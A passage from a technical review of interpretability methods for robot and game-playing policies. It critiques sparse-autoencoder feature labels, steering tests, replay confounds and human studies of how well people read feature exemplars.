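| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

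In layer 5 on LIBERO, 18 of the 20 sampled features were interpretable. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 70% to 97%, but even 70% of the dictionary would be about 1,430 features. If only 32 features are general, about 98% of the interpretable ones must be memorised. A memorised feature can still be interpretable, because a "visual state" can be the look of one kitchen. Anyone can interpret the clips of a feature that fires whenever that kitchen is in view, but a viewer who notices the grasp instead of the tablecloth will give the feature a label that is much too broad.

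Despite the name, the average "memorised" feature must be active in more than a single recording. The SAE keeps 100 features active at each step. Even if the 32 general features were always on, the 2,012 others would share the remaining 68 places, so each would be on for about 3.4% of all steps on average. That is equivalent to 57 whole episodes, more than the roughly 42 that LIBERO has per task. A few very active features could account for much of this average, but many of the memorised features are probably tied to a task or a scene rather than to one demonstration.

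Some features fall between general and episode-specific. One DROID feature activates most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office, but it also activates weakly on chess boards elsewhere. The top clips alone would suggest memorisation, but the weaker activations suggest that the feature is more general.

The evidence for the best general features is stronger than a resemblance among ten clips. F1129 (number 1129 in the LIBERO dictionary) fires when the robot first grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. It switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two, which would not be expected from a feature tied to one kitchen. F1902 is active while the robot carries the object, and its activation grows roughly in proportion as the object nears its destination. F128 rises as the gripper lines up above an object before a grasp, and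 F445 fires near the end of the task, mostly on the last placement. All four fire in more than 99% of LIBERO episodes.

DROID is a more demanding example because its scenes vary more. F158 fires as the robot moves from one part of a task to the next. In an episode with eight bottles, it switched on 16 times, each time as a bottle came into the wrist camera's view or the goal plate became visible during a grasp. F586 fires on pinch grasps of thin things such as plate edges and towels, and at about half strength on wider grasps of cans and blocks. Swann and colleagues interpret it as encoding how far the gripper is open. F165 fires when the target is visible between the open jaws, but also early in some episodes, when the gripper passes over other objects.

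### Steering F128 and F1902

Swann and colleagues then steered two of the LIBERO features in simulation. To steer a feature, they added a multiple of its decoder direction to every token's vector in layer 5, from the tenth step to the end of the episode. The policy plans 50 steps at a time but carries out only five before it receives new images, so the new images showed the effects of the steering.

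They steered F128, the alignment feature, in three tasks: moving a black bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. In each, the robot approached the object it was supposed to grasp and hovered above it without picking it up. They steered F1902, the carrying feature, in the bowl and soup tasks and in one where the robot puts a white mug on a plate. In these, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In the soup task, it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

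These effects match what the clips suggested, and they recur across tasks, as one would expect of general features. But Swann and colleagues don't give the number of trials per task, and they don't report steering a random or unrelated feature in the same tasks. The missing comparison matters more for F128, because any large disturbance to the robot's activations could stop it from grasping, and a random direction of the same size might also leave it hovering. It is harder to explain in this way why the robot would go directly to the destination with an empty gripper. Both features are also favourable cases, since Swann and colleagues say that many features with clean clips had little or unpredictable effect when steered. Steering memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to make the robot repeat memorised behaviour.

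A separate experiment steered ten random SAE features from each of eight layers, each in five episodes, and measured how far the gripper moved from its usual path. Steering in the first layer of the action expert displaced it most, and steering in PaliGemma layers displaced it less than steering in action-expert layers at the same depth. These measurements don't show whether steering random features can make the arm hover or skip a grasp.

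*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which ranks features by their relation to events in an episode, explains why steering at layer 17 of PaliGemma had no effect. The action expert uses values that PaliGemma computes on the way to that layer's output, but the policy discards the output itself. The counts of general features across four layers still include layer 17, where a feature can fire at every grasp in every scene without its recorded activation influencing the robot.

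All these steering tests took place in simulation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues have also used SAE features to change which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction.

Grant and colleagues raise another problem with steering single features. A policy might act on an object or move to where that object stood during training, and the two coincide in every learned feature. To separate them, Grant and colleagues recorded activations from the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then copied them into the model while it controlled a real robot arm on another task. They also moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, but went to the new one without the copied activations. They copied whole layers, so the result may not apply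 to F1902. But in the three tasks where Swann and colleagues steered F1902, "go to the destination" and "go to these coordinates" could produce the same movement. Steering it after moving the basket would distinguish the two.

### How reliable the classification is

The near-perfect accuracy on the labelled features is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier predicts the labels from coverage, onset count and activation strength, which Swann and colleagues also used to assign them. They also looked for bursts by eye in the viewer, which is close to judging onset count and run length directly. High accuracy therefore shows mainly that the labelling was consistent. They left out the ambiguous features, so the accuracy is also little guide to how the classifier handles difficult ones.

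Half the features in the labelled set were general, but almost all the features in the dictionary are memorised. If the classifier wrongly called 1% of the memorised features in the LIBERO layer general, they would make up about 20 of the 32 features it called general. The labelled set had only fifteen memorised examples, far too few to detect a 1% error rate.

Swann and colleagues describe two general features that the classifier missed. F1939 fires in 73% of LIBERO episodes, always within the first 20 steps, and seems to represent the robot's starting pose. It switches on only once per episode. Putting its measures into the LIBERO formula gives

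$$-4.20 + 1.89(1.00) + 1.80(0.732) + 0.52(0.037) - 0.36(0.127) \approx -1.02$$

which is a probability of 0.27. Even with a coverage of 100%, its probability would stay below 0.4. A feature for any event that happens once per episode will have the same difficulty unless its activation is much stronger, however many scenes it appears in. F445, the task-completion feature, passed with only 0.58.

The other missed feature, F1381, concerns lids. It fires in 116 of the 135 DROID episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid" and in 336 others, which Swann and colleagues say also involve lids, as when the robot has to open a pot. The classifier gives F1381 a low score because it switches on once per episode and fires in only 23% of episodes. But Swann and colleagues also describe it as active "during the grasp of a lid", which is hard to reconcile with its relative run length of 0.99. If a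 feature is on for nearly the whole episode, we can't tell from its timing that it responds to the grasp. It might respond to a lid or a pot in view, in which case it would still be general but would need a different label.

The classifier can also mistake a narrow feature for a general one. A feature that fires in just one LIBERO episode, in three short bursts, would get a probability of about 0.81 of being general, because its onset count alone is enough to put it over the threshold. None of the four measures counts scenes, either. All 454 episodes of one LIBERO suite, LIBERO-Object, share a single base scene, so a feature confined to that scene could reach a coverage of 27%, which is within the 20% to 90% range that Swann and colleagues give as typical for general features. They would catch such a feature when labelling by hand, because they look at the scenes, but the classifier could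 miss it.

Swann and colleagues think the comparison between datasets matters more than the absolute counts. They conclude that larger and more varied training data produces a larger share of general features, since the share rises from LIBERO-Goal to all of LIBERO to DROID. This is plausible, but the three cases differ in more than their training data. The DROID classifier is different, and it would give F1939 a probability of 0.64, enough to count as general. LIBERO-Goal is also the only one of the three that they studied with OpenVLA, and they name an OpenVLA checkpoint fine-tuned on another part of LIBERO. Applying both classifiers to both π0.5 dictionaries would show how much of the difference between those two comes from the classifiers.

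The claim that memorisation is common in these policies is more credible than any exact percentage. Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO succeed on more than 90% of its standard tasks, but Grant and colleagues cite tests in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after small changes to the objects' positions. This suggests that the policy depends on recorded layouts, but it doesn't show that 98% of its features do.

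### Could averaging create the result?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the method causes the shortage of general features, and they report finding many with an SAE fitted to each token separately. Averaging tokens could plausibly cause the shortage, because it dilutes the signal from a gripper closing in a few image patches but preserves the signal from a table or wall that fills many patches for the whole episode. An SAE trained to reconstruct these averages might well use most of its features to distinguish scenes.

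Swann and colleagues averaged partly because storing every token from one layer for their DROID episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. They also tried a finer version, which kept each word of the instruction separate but still averaged the 256 patches of each camera image into one vector, and found it less interpretable. They found signs of generality in fewer than ten features per layer, and the words that activated these most were often "the" or "and". One feature fired on the nouns in the instruction and never on the camera images. Another fired on lids and pots in the images as well as on the word "pot", but only in a narrow group of episodes.

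This is some evidence against the idea that averaging alone hides general features. It isn't conclusive, because the detail of a grasp would be in the patches, and this version averaged those too. Swann and colleagues think that token-level SAEs need more training data.

Grant and colleagues found that averaging can destroy information the policy needs. When they replaced π0.5's action-expert activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the policy succeeded in 81% of runs if the SAE handled each token separately, but in only 3% if it handled the average of the 50 action tokens. The averaged version could no longer distinguish approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task, even though the SAE reproduced more than 95% of the variance in its training data. However, they averaged action tokens, not image patches, and copying one vector into 50 places could well break a policy regardless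 of what the SAE's features mean. Averaging made almost no difference for another policy, SmolVLA.

Training several SAEs from different random seeds can't resolve this dispute. Swann and colleagues did this for the LIBERO layer and found that the strongest features in an example episode reappeared with similar timing, which makes the features less likely to be accidents of SAE training. But all the SAEs learned from the same averaged vectors, so any bias from averaging would also reappear, and a memorised feature can be as reproducible as a general one.

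### Using the measures to compare policies

The four measures require only recorded activations, so a team can calculate them during training without running the robot. Swann and colleagues did this for successive checkpoints of π0.5 trained on DROID. Coverage fell and relative run length rose, which suggests growing memorisation. The trends reversed with *knowledge insulation*, a training technique meant to preserve what the model learned before fine-tuning. The changes were small. The median probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000, compared with 0.206 under knowledge insulation. Swann and colleagues say only that the results "weakly suggest" the measures could track how well a policy generalises.

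In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) use the same four measures to compare ordinary VLAs with policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. They divide general features into *reactive* ones, which describe the current situation, and *predictive* ones, which carry information about what comes next. For example, a grasp feature would be reactive if it fires while the fingers are closed, and could be predictive if it fires reliably just before they close.

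To make this distinction, Mai and colleagues add three measures: how closely the feature's direction matches the network's internal state a few steps later, how often the feature is still active then, and how well its activation predicts the coming actions. They again train their classifier on hand-labelled features. They find the clearest predictive structure in policies that first generate future images and then choose actions.

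A feature can score high on the first two of these measures without predicting anything. Neighbouring frames of a robot video look much alike, so a feature that describes the present scene will usually match the scene half a second later too. The tablecloth feature would score well on both, since the tablecloth is still there and the feature is still on. Comparing each score with how well the feature matches the current state would show whether the feature carries extra information about the future.

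## Time, scene and viewpoint in replays

Neighbouring frames look so alike that a long recording contains far fewer independent observations than frames. Clips from different moments can also depend on each other. If most of a gallery comes from a handful of episodes, clips that show the same grasp also share a kitchen, a camera angle and a routine.

### Twenty clips from two episodes

Suppose the mug team draws $n$ of the feature's firings at random, independently of each other, and the label fits every one. If the feature's precision were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound on precision is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

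$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent draws, all fitting the label | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on precision | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% | 86% | 95% |

The earlier bound of 86% assumes 20 independent draws. If the 20 clips come from only two episodes, and all the clips from an episode show much the same thing, the team effectively has two draws, and the bound falls to 22%. The feature in the worked example, with a precision of 45%, would pass a test of two draws about 20% of the time.

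Most galleries fall between these cases. Survey statisticians correct for grouped samples by dividing the number of observations by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of clips per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between clips from the same episode. With ten clips from each of two episodes and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 20 clips count as about 3.6 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 44%. If every clip fits the label, though, the team can't estimate $\rho$ from them, so counting episodes rather than clips is safer.

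Drawing each clip from a different episode is better still, if the feature's episode coverage is high enough. Each episode's chance of selection should be proportional to its number of firings, because weighting episodes equally would give an average over episodes rather than over firings. Even then, 20 episodes from one kitchen support a claim about that kitchen only.

The formula assumes random draws, so it doesn't apply directly to top clips. If the team drew 20 clips at random from the feature's 200 strongest firings, the 86% bound would apply only to those 200. In the worked example, 98% of the 200 are grasps, compared with 45% of all firings.

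### Approach, decision, contact or elapsed time

The mug feature peaks around the grasp, just after the arm finishes its approach and the policy selects the action to close the gripper. Every episode follows the same routine, so the peak also comes about the same number of steps after the start.

To separate these, the team can note when each event happens and compare it with the step at which the feature switches on. Here are invented numbers for four grasps:

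| Grasp | Arm starts to descend | Policy commands the gripper to close | Fingers touch the mug | Feature switches on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 34 | 38 | 35 |
| 2 | 22 | 45 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 60 | 71 | 79 | 72 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | 43 | 41 |

In the replay of grasp 2, the command and the touch are a fifth of a second apart, too close for a viewer to tell which one the feature follows. Across all four grasps, the feature switches on exactly one step after the command. The touch can't be the cause, because it comes one to seven steps after the feature switches on. The start of the arm's descent is a poor explanation, because the delay between it and the feature switching on varies from 12 to 26 steps. Elapsed time is also a poor explanation, because the feature switches on anywhere from step 35 to step 72.

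With hundreds of grasps, the team would cut out the trace around each one, line the traces up on one event and average them. The average rises most steeply when the traces are lined up on the event that the feature follows, and lining them up on any other event blurs the rise. This works only if the gaps between events vary. If all the mugs were the same width, the fingers might always touch the mug four steps after the command, and the average would rise equally steeply whether the team lined the traces up on the command or the touch. Mugs of different widths would help, because closing fingers reach a wide mug sooner.

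The team can also shift the whole trace in time. Let $a_t$ be the activation at step $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 at steps where the policy commands the gripper to close and 0 at all others. The overlap at a shift of $k$ steps is

$$C(k) = \sum_t a_t \, e_{t+k}$$

A maximum at a positive $k$ means that the feature tends to be most active $k$ steps before the command. Some overlap arises by chance, so the team should compare the maximum with what it gets after shifting each trace by a large random amount. It should also pair the trace from each episode with the commands from a different episode. If the overlap stays just as strong, the feature follows the stage of the episode, whether or not a grasp happens then. (Matching traces to a template of the event can automate such comparisons.)

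If the robot closes its gripper after every approach, shifting and aligning may not separate the approach from the closing. The team then needs *matched non-events*, moments that resemble a grasp in all but one respect.

| Moment | Feature for the approach | Feature for the decision to close | Feature for contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm comes down to a mug, then pulls away with open fingers | Fires | Silent | Silent |
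| The fingers close on air, far from any mug | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| A person pushes a mug against the resting, open fingers | Silent | Silent | Fires |

The matches are rarely perfect. For example, π0.5 plans 50 steps at a time, so it may already have planned to close the gripper before the robot pulls away. To test whether the feature tracks elapsed time, the team can make the robot wait five seconds before it starts. If the feature's peak moves with the grasp, the feature isn't tracking time since the start.

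*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that probably did track time. It played CoinRun, a game in which the player runs right, past buzzsaws, enemies and lava, to reach a coin. The game normally generates levels at random, but for one experiment the researchers trained a network on only 100 fixed levels. Its estimate of the chance of success rose smoothly during a level, which suggested that it had memorised how many steps were left. The features behind this estimate focused on irrelevant background objects. The network receives one frame at a time and has no memory, so it presumably recognised its place in the level from the background rather than by counting steps. Two networks trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only about 63% of new ones, while networks trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new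 ones.

In a game without randomness, replays cannot show whether a unit responds to an event or to elapsed time. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied recurrent policies for seven Atari games in which the same actions always have the same results. They converted each policy into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of memory states and moves between them according to the frames it receives. They then removed branches one at a time, keeping each cut that did not noticeably lower the score. All seven machines became fixed sequences of actions that did not depend on the screen, with no loss of score. In such a game, if the ball reaches the paddle at the same step in every run, a unit that counts steps produces the same replays as one that detects the ball. A random delay at the start of each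 run would distinguish the two units.

The pruned machines differ from the original policies. Before pruning, every game except Boxing had machines that sometimes branched on what was on the screen, though not always for a good reason. One branch in Pong depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between even and odd rounds. In Lunar Lander, which has randomness, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning, so its use of the screen probably mattered.

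Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, at first misread a Pong agent's winning shot. Watching it play, they thought it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They then blurred small parts of the frame to see which ones affected its choice of action. As the agent lined up the shot, blurring anything except its own paddle had little effect, and blurring the ball had almost none. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this predictable opponent.

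### Long episodes and padding

Differences in episode length can also produce a false label. Suppose the mug robot's recordings stop when the mug is on the shelf, usually by step 140, while failed attempts run to the 200-step limit. A feature that grows steadily with time will reach its highest values only in the failures. Every clip in its gallery will show a failed attempt, so "failing" will look like the obvious label. The team can expose the mistake by cutting all episodes at step 140, or by comparing successes and failures at the same step.

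Many networks need all the sequences in a batch to be the same length, so engineers extend the shorter ones with blank steps, called padding. Lemonari, Charalambous and Chrysanthou (2026), in *Trajeform*, trained a network to compress and rebuild about 2,000 recorded paths of people in places such as a campus and a shopping street. They padded paths shorter than the maximum of 104 frames. They show one feature's activations on two of these paths. The overall pattern is the same in both, but the number of active frames differs and matches each path's length before padding. They take this as a sign that the feature learns the length of the path.

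Two samples can't rule out the simpler explanation that the feature responds to any real movement. Such a feature would also stop where the padding begins, and its total activation would grow with the length of the path even if the network never used it to measure length. Plotting the other features in the layer would show whether they stop at the same point. Lemonari and colleagues could also cut one path to several lengths and compare the activations on the frames that all the versions share. If those activations don't change, the feature probably just marks where there is data.

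### The same kitchen or the same action?

Clips can resemble each other because they show the same place. Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, measured this in V-JEPA 2.1, a network trained on unlabeled video. They used short clips, each showing one brief action, from Ego-Exo4D, a collection that includes video from head-mounted cameras. They averaged the network's output for each clip into a single vector, or *embedding*, of 1,664 numbers, then compared pairs of embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

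| Pair of clips | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring actions in one recording | 0.975 |
| Actions far apart in one recording | 0.964 |
| Same action in different recordings | 0.944 |
| Random clips from different recordings | 0.886 |

On average, two clips from distant parts of one recording were more alike than two clips of the same action from different recordings. A search of this space for clips similar to a grasp would tend to return other moments from the same kitchen. Clips of the same action were still closer than random pairs, but part of that effect may come from the scene, since people tend to do the same thing in similar places.

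These similarities are between whole embeddings, not single features. A feature could respond to grasps in every kitchen even if most of the embedding encodes the kitchen. The result is therefore a good reason to check a feature for scene effects, but not evidence that any particular feature has them.

For the mug feature, the team could compare grasps with matched non-grasps, both in the kitchen that dominates the gallery and in other kitchens. A general grasp feature would fire on grasps in every kitchen, while a feature for the first kitchen would fire there on grasps and non-grasps alike. If the feature fires only on grasps in the first kitchen, its label should mention both the action and the kitchen.

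Another option is to change how the recording looks but keep the movement. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) does this for networks that process video. Some of its pairs show the same video in two styles, with different colours and textures but identical movement. In other pairs, the individual frames carry the same information but the movement differs. A unit whose activations agree across the two styles is likely to encode movement, and one whose activations agree despite the changed movement is likely to encode appearance. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) uses correlations between activations on such pairs to sort units into static, dynamic, joint and residual ones. Because changing the style doesn't change the layout of the scene, the test would probably catch a feature that responds to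 the red of a tablecloth but could miss one that responds to how the room is arranged.

### Moving the coin

In a game, researchers can move the objects. CoinRun normally puts the coin at the far right end of the level, so in every replay of a successful run the player heads both right and toward the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels, then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the failure and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins in any position.

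An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so researchers need a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of a preference for coins. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

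Hilton and colleagues labelled their network's features by looking at the image patches that activated each one most, and one feature's patches clearly showed coins. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins. Coins then appeared in the top patches for several features, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. In one run that they plotted, the network's estimate of success rose most when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right.

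They call the exemplar results somewhat inconclusive. In a comment on the post, Hilton notes that they had picked the features using the altered levels, so a coin feature might still exist but have too little influence there to be picked. The two versions of the game also look slightly different. He adds that in his own network, all the exemplars for one feature show buzzsaws, although the feature often responds to platforms without any.

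Hilton and colleagues tested their label for another feature, "buzzsaw obstacle", by editing the network's weights so that the feature no longer affected later layers. The share of levels in which the agent died on a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from enemies did not increase. This is good evidence that the network used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. But when they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, the share rose to 32.20%. Removing the feature had only about 39% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

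In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) altered scenes to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a frame that most affect a network's output. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A map with a bright patch around a gap in the wall seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim at such gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the bright patch did not move with the gap, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. They also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

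They changed the game's state instead of painting over pixels, so the game drew the new frames. They warn that a change can still affect more than the researcher intends. If the mug team moves a mug to the other end of the table, for example, the arm's path and the time of the grasp also change.

### What the network received

People who watch a replay may see more than the network did. Hilton and colleagues' network received images of 64 by 64 pixels. In one run, its estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because of a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, which it had apparently mistaken for a coin. A viewer watching at full resolution would have had trouble finding the cause. In another run, the agent jumped into a buzzsaw that an enemy had briefly hidden from view. Without memory, the network could not keep track of the hidden buzzsaw as a viewer would.

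Viewers can also overlook inputs that are visible on the screen. Two small squares in the corner of each CoinRun frame show the agent's speed, and the coin feature also responded strongly when the first square was white, which means the agent was running right at full speed. Hilton and colleagues found this by looking at the strongest example for each screen position separately. A gallery of the strongest patches from anywhere on the screen had shown coins.

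Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with a few extra pixels at the top that encoded an expert's most likely action, and trained others with random values in those pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. Of 31 students who watched videos of Breakout, 68% thought the agent with the useful pixels relied mainly on the ball. After seeing saliency maps, 68% named the extra pixels.

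A replay of a recurrent policy doesn't show the contents of its memory. To see when memory matters, Greydanus and colleagues reduced the values in an agent's memory cells by 1% and measured how much its choice of action changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but the pattern was less clear in Space Invaders. So a replay may leave out part of the explanation at the moment a viewer is most likely to study. Greydanus and colleagues caution that the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that point. Reducing the signal from the current frame by 1% at the same steps would provide a comparison.

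Frames that look unrelated may still lead to the same internal state. An earlier method reduces a finite-state machine to the fewest states that preserve its behaviour, and it cut one Pong machine from 384 states to four. Danesh and colleagues show four frames that look very different to a person but lead to the same state of a reduced Pong machine. The frames share a state because the machine will respond to later frames in the same way after any of them. A viewer who found no common object in the frames might wrongly conclude that the state had no function. However, Danesh and colleagues say the reduction merged states with different meanings, so a single unit in the original network need not behave this way.

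To test whether something other than the image affects the feature, the team can search for pairs of frames that look almost identical but have very different activations. If the policy is recurrent, the team could then replay the same frames with the memory from another episode. For the mug robot's VLA, the missing input is most likely the instruction. If every episode begins with "put the mug on the shelf", the feature may depend on the word "mug", and video clips alone wouldn't show that. The team should print the instruction beside each replay, show the camera images at the resolution the policy receives, and run the same scene with an instruction that doesn't mention a mug.

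## How well people and language models read exemplars

A feature's label depends on who interprets the clips as well as on the clips. People may find a gallery convincing and still be unable to predict which new clips would activate the feature. Researchers have tested what people learn from exemplars, mostly with images. They have also automated these tests, with one language model writing a label and another using it to predict activations.

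### Telling a strong activator from a weak one

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people can predict activations in InceptionV1. Each trial tested one *channel*, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in an image. The participant saw nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least, along with two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant had to pick the new photograph that activates the channel more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

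In the first experiment, ten people were right on 92% of trials when the exemplars were real photographs and on 82% when they were synthesised images. Without exemplars, they did little better than chance. On the trials they got right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The new images were photographs too, which may have favoured real exemplars. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair, because people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs.

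In a second experiment, with 23 people, those who knew such networks well did not score significantly better than those who didn't. The number of exemplars mattered more: participants were right 73% of the time with one top photograph and 91% of the time with nine from the top and nine from the bottom. Three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions. Such images may not help with SAE features, because most inputs tie for the lowest activation at zero.

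To give people the best possible chance, the researchers had them choose between two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested less extreme photographs in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They kept the same exemplars but took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the channel's activations, then from the 95th and the 85th. In both networks they tested, accuracy dropped sharply at the first step and kept falling as the photographs became less extreme. The channels that people read best in the easy version did not necessarily stay easy to read in the harder ones.

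The researchers checked whether the weaker activations reflected some other behaviour of the channel, which the exemplars had never shown. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, though a channel's meaning could still change gradually along a smooth range. Either way, people who had studied the strongest examples were poor at predicting the channel's behaviour at slightly weaker activations. For the mug-shelving robot, viewers who can match one strongly activating grasp to another may do much worse with the feature's ordinary firings.

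Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran their 2023 experiment mainly to find out whether larger networks have units that are easier to read. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part online and gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With real photographs as exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time in the easy version of the task, and no network was clearly easier to read than GoogLeNet. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse.

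The experiment is evidence that larger networks do not automatically have more readable units. It can't show how readable the features of current models are, because these networks all date from before 2025 and the experiment tested their own units rather than SAE features. The researchers also found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit responds and how easy it is to read, though they had expected that rarely responding units might be easier because they are probably more specific. Sparsity alone may therefore not be enough to make an SAE feature easy to read.

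The scores are also more reliable for whole networks than for single units, because each unit received just 30 answers. A unit with 24 correct answers would score 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A list of the "most readable" units would therefore partly reflect luck.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose a viewer sees nine clips of the robot grasping a mug, then has to choose between a tenth grasp and a clip of the arm moving. Almost anyone would pick the grasp, and they would be right whether the feature responds to the grip or to the stopped arm. To choose correctly, the viewer only has to notice something that tends to accompany high activation.

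Photographs can be ambiguous too. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responded to the feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants chose the right image, and that they don't know how participants did it.

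Some of the participants' success may come from simple visual matching. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human participant with a program that measures how similar each of the two new photographs looks to the nine exemplars and picks the closer match. Its agreement with people's choices in the 2023 experiment reached 0.71 for the early layers of one network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers, where units tend to respond to objects rather than textures. The program uses no hypothesis about what causes an activation, so where people chose the same photographs, their choices are little evidence that they had one.

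A better test is whether viewers can predict how changing part of the input would affect the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should expect a square over the eyes to lower the activation more than one over the ears.

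Each participant saw nine exemplars of one kind, or none. There were 50 online participants in each of the five conditions.

| Exemplars | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Real photographs, synthesised images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred outside the important patch | 66% to 68% |

Without exemplars, people still did better than chance because they could guess that the main object mattered more than the background. Two simple rules did better still. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. Exemplars raised people's accuracy by six to eight percentage points, which put them three to five points above the simple rules.

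People learned much less from exemplars about causes than about which images go together, and the difference is larger than it appears from the raw percentages. A crude model is that exemplars give the viewer the answer on some trials and don't help on the others. They would then have to give the answer on 84% of trials to raise accuracy from 50% to 92%, as in the earlier task, but on only 15% to 20% of trials to raise it from 60% to between 66% and 68%, as in this one.

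The blurred photographs showed clearly only the patch that mattered most to the channel, so participants knew where to look, but they did no better than with ordinary photographs. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results, since the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The test itself may have been part of the difficulty, because a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that drives the channel, and participants did better when the two squares had very different effects. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested only a small sample of channels, all from one older network.

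The mug team could run a similar test with video. It would show viewers of the gallery the same grasp twice, once with the gripper masked and once with the mug masked, and ask which version keeps the feature more active. It would then check their answers by running the policy on both versions. The team should compare their scores with those of viewers who haven't seen the gallery, rather than with chance, because some people may do better than chance without any exemplars. Guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 right only 2% of the time, but a person who is right 60% of the time without exemplars would do so about 13% of the time.

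### Judging an agent from its play

People often watch recordings of an agent to judge its whole policy rather than one feature. Students did this with Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent and misjudged what it relied on. Judging a policy correctly would not show that people can read features, because someone could predict an agent's every move while knowing nothing about its internal units.

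*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAE features help people understand how an agent changes during training. The agent was a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. The researchers ran transcripts of its games through a different model, Gemma, and recorded the activations of features from an SAE fitted to Gemma. These features therefore describe the text of the games, not the agent's internal state.

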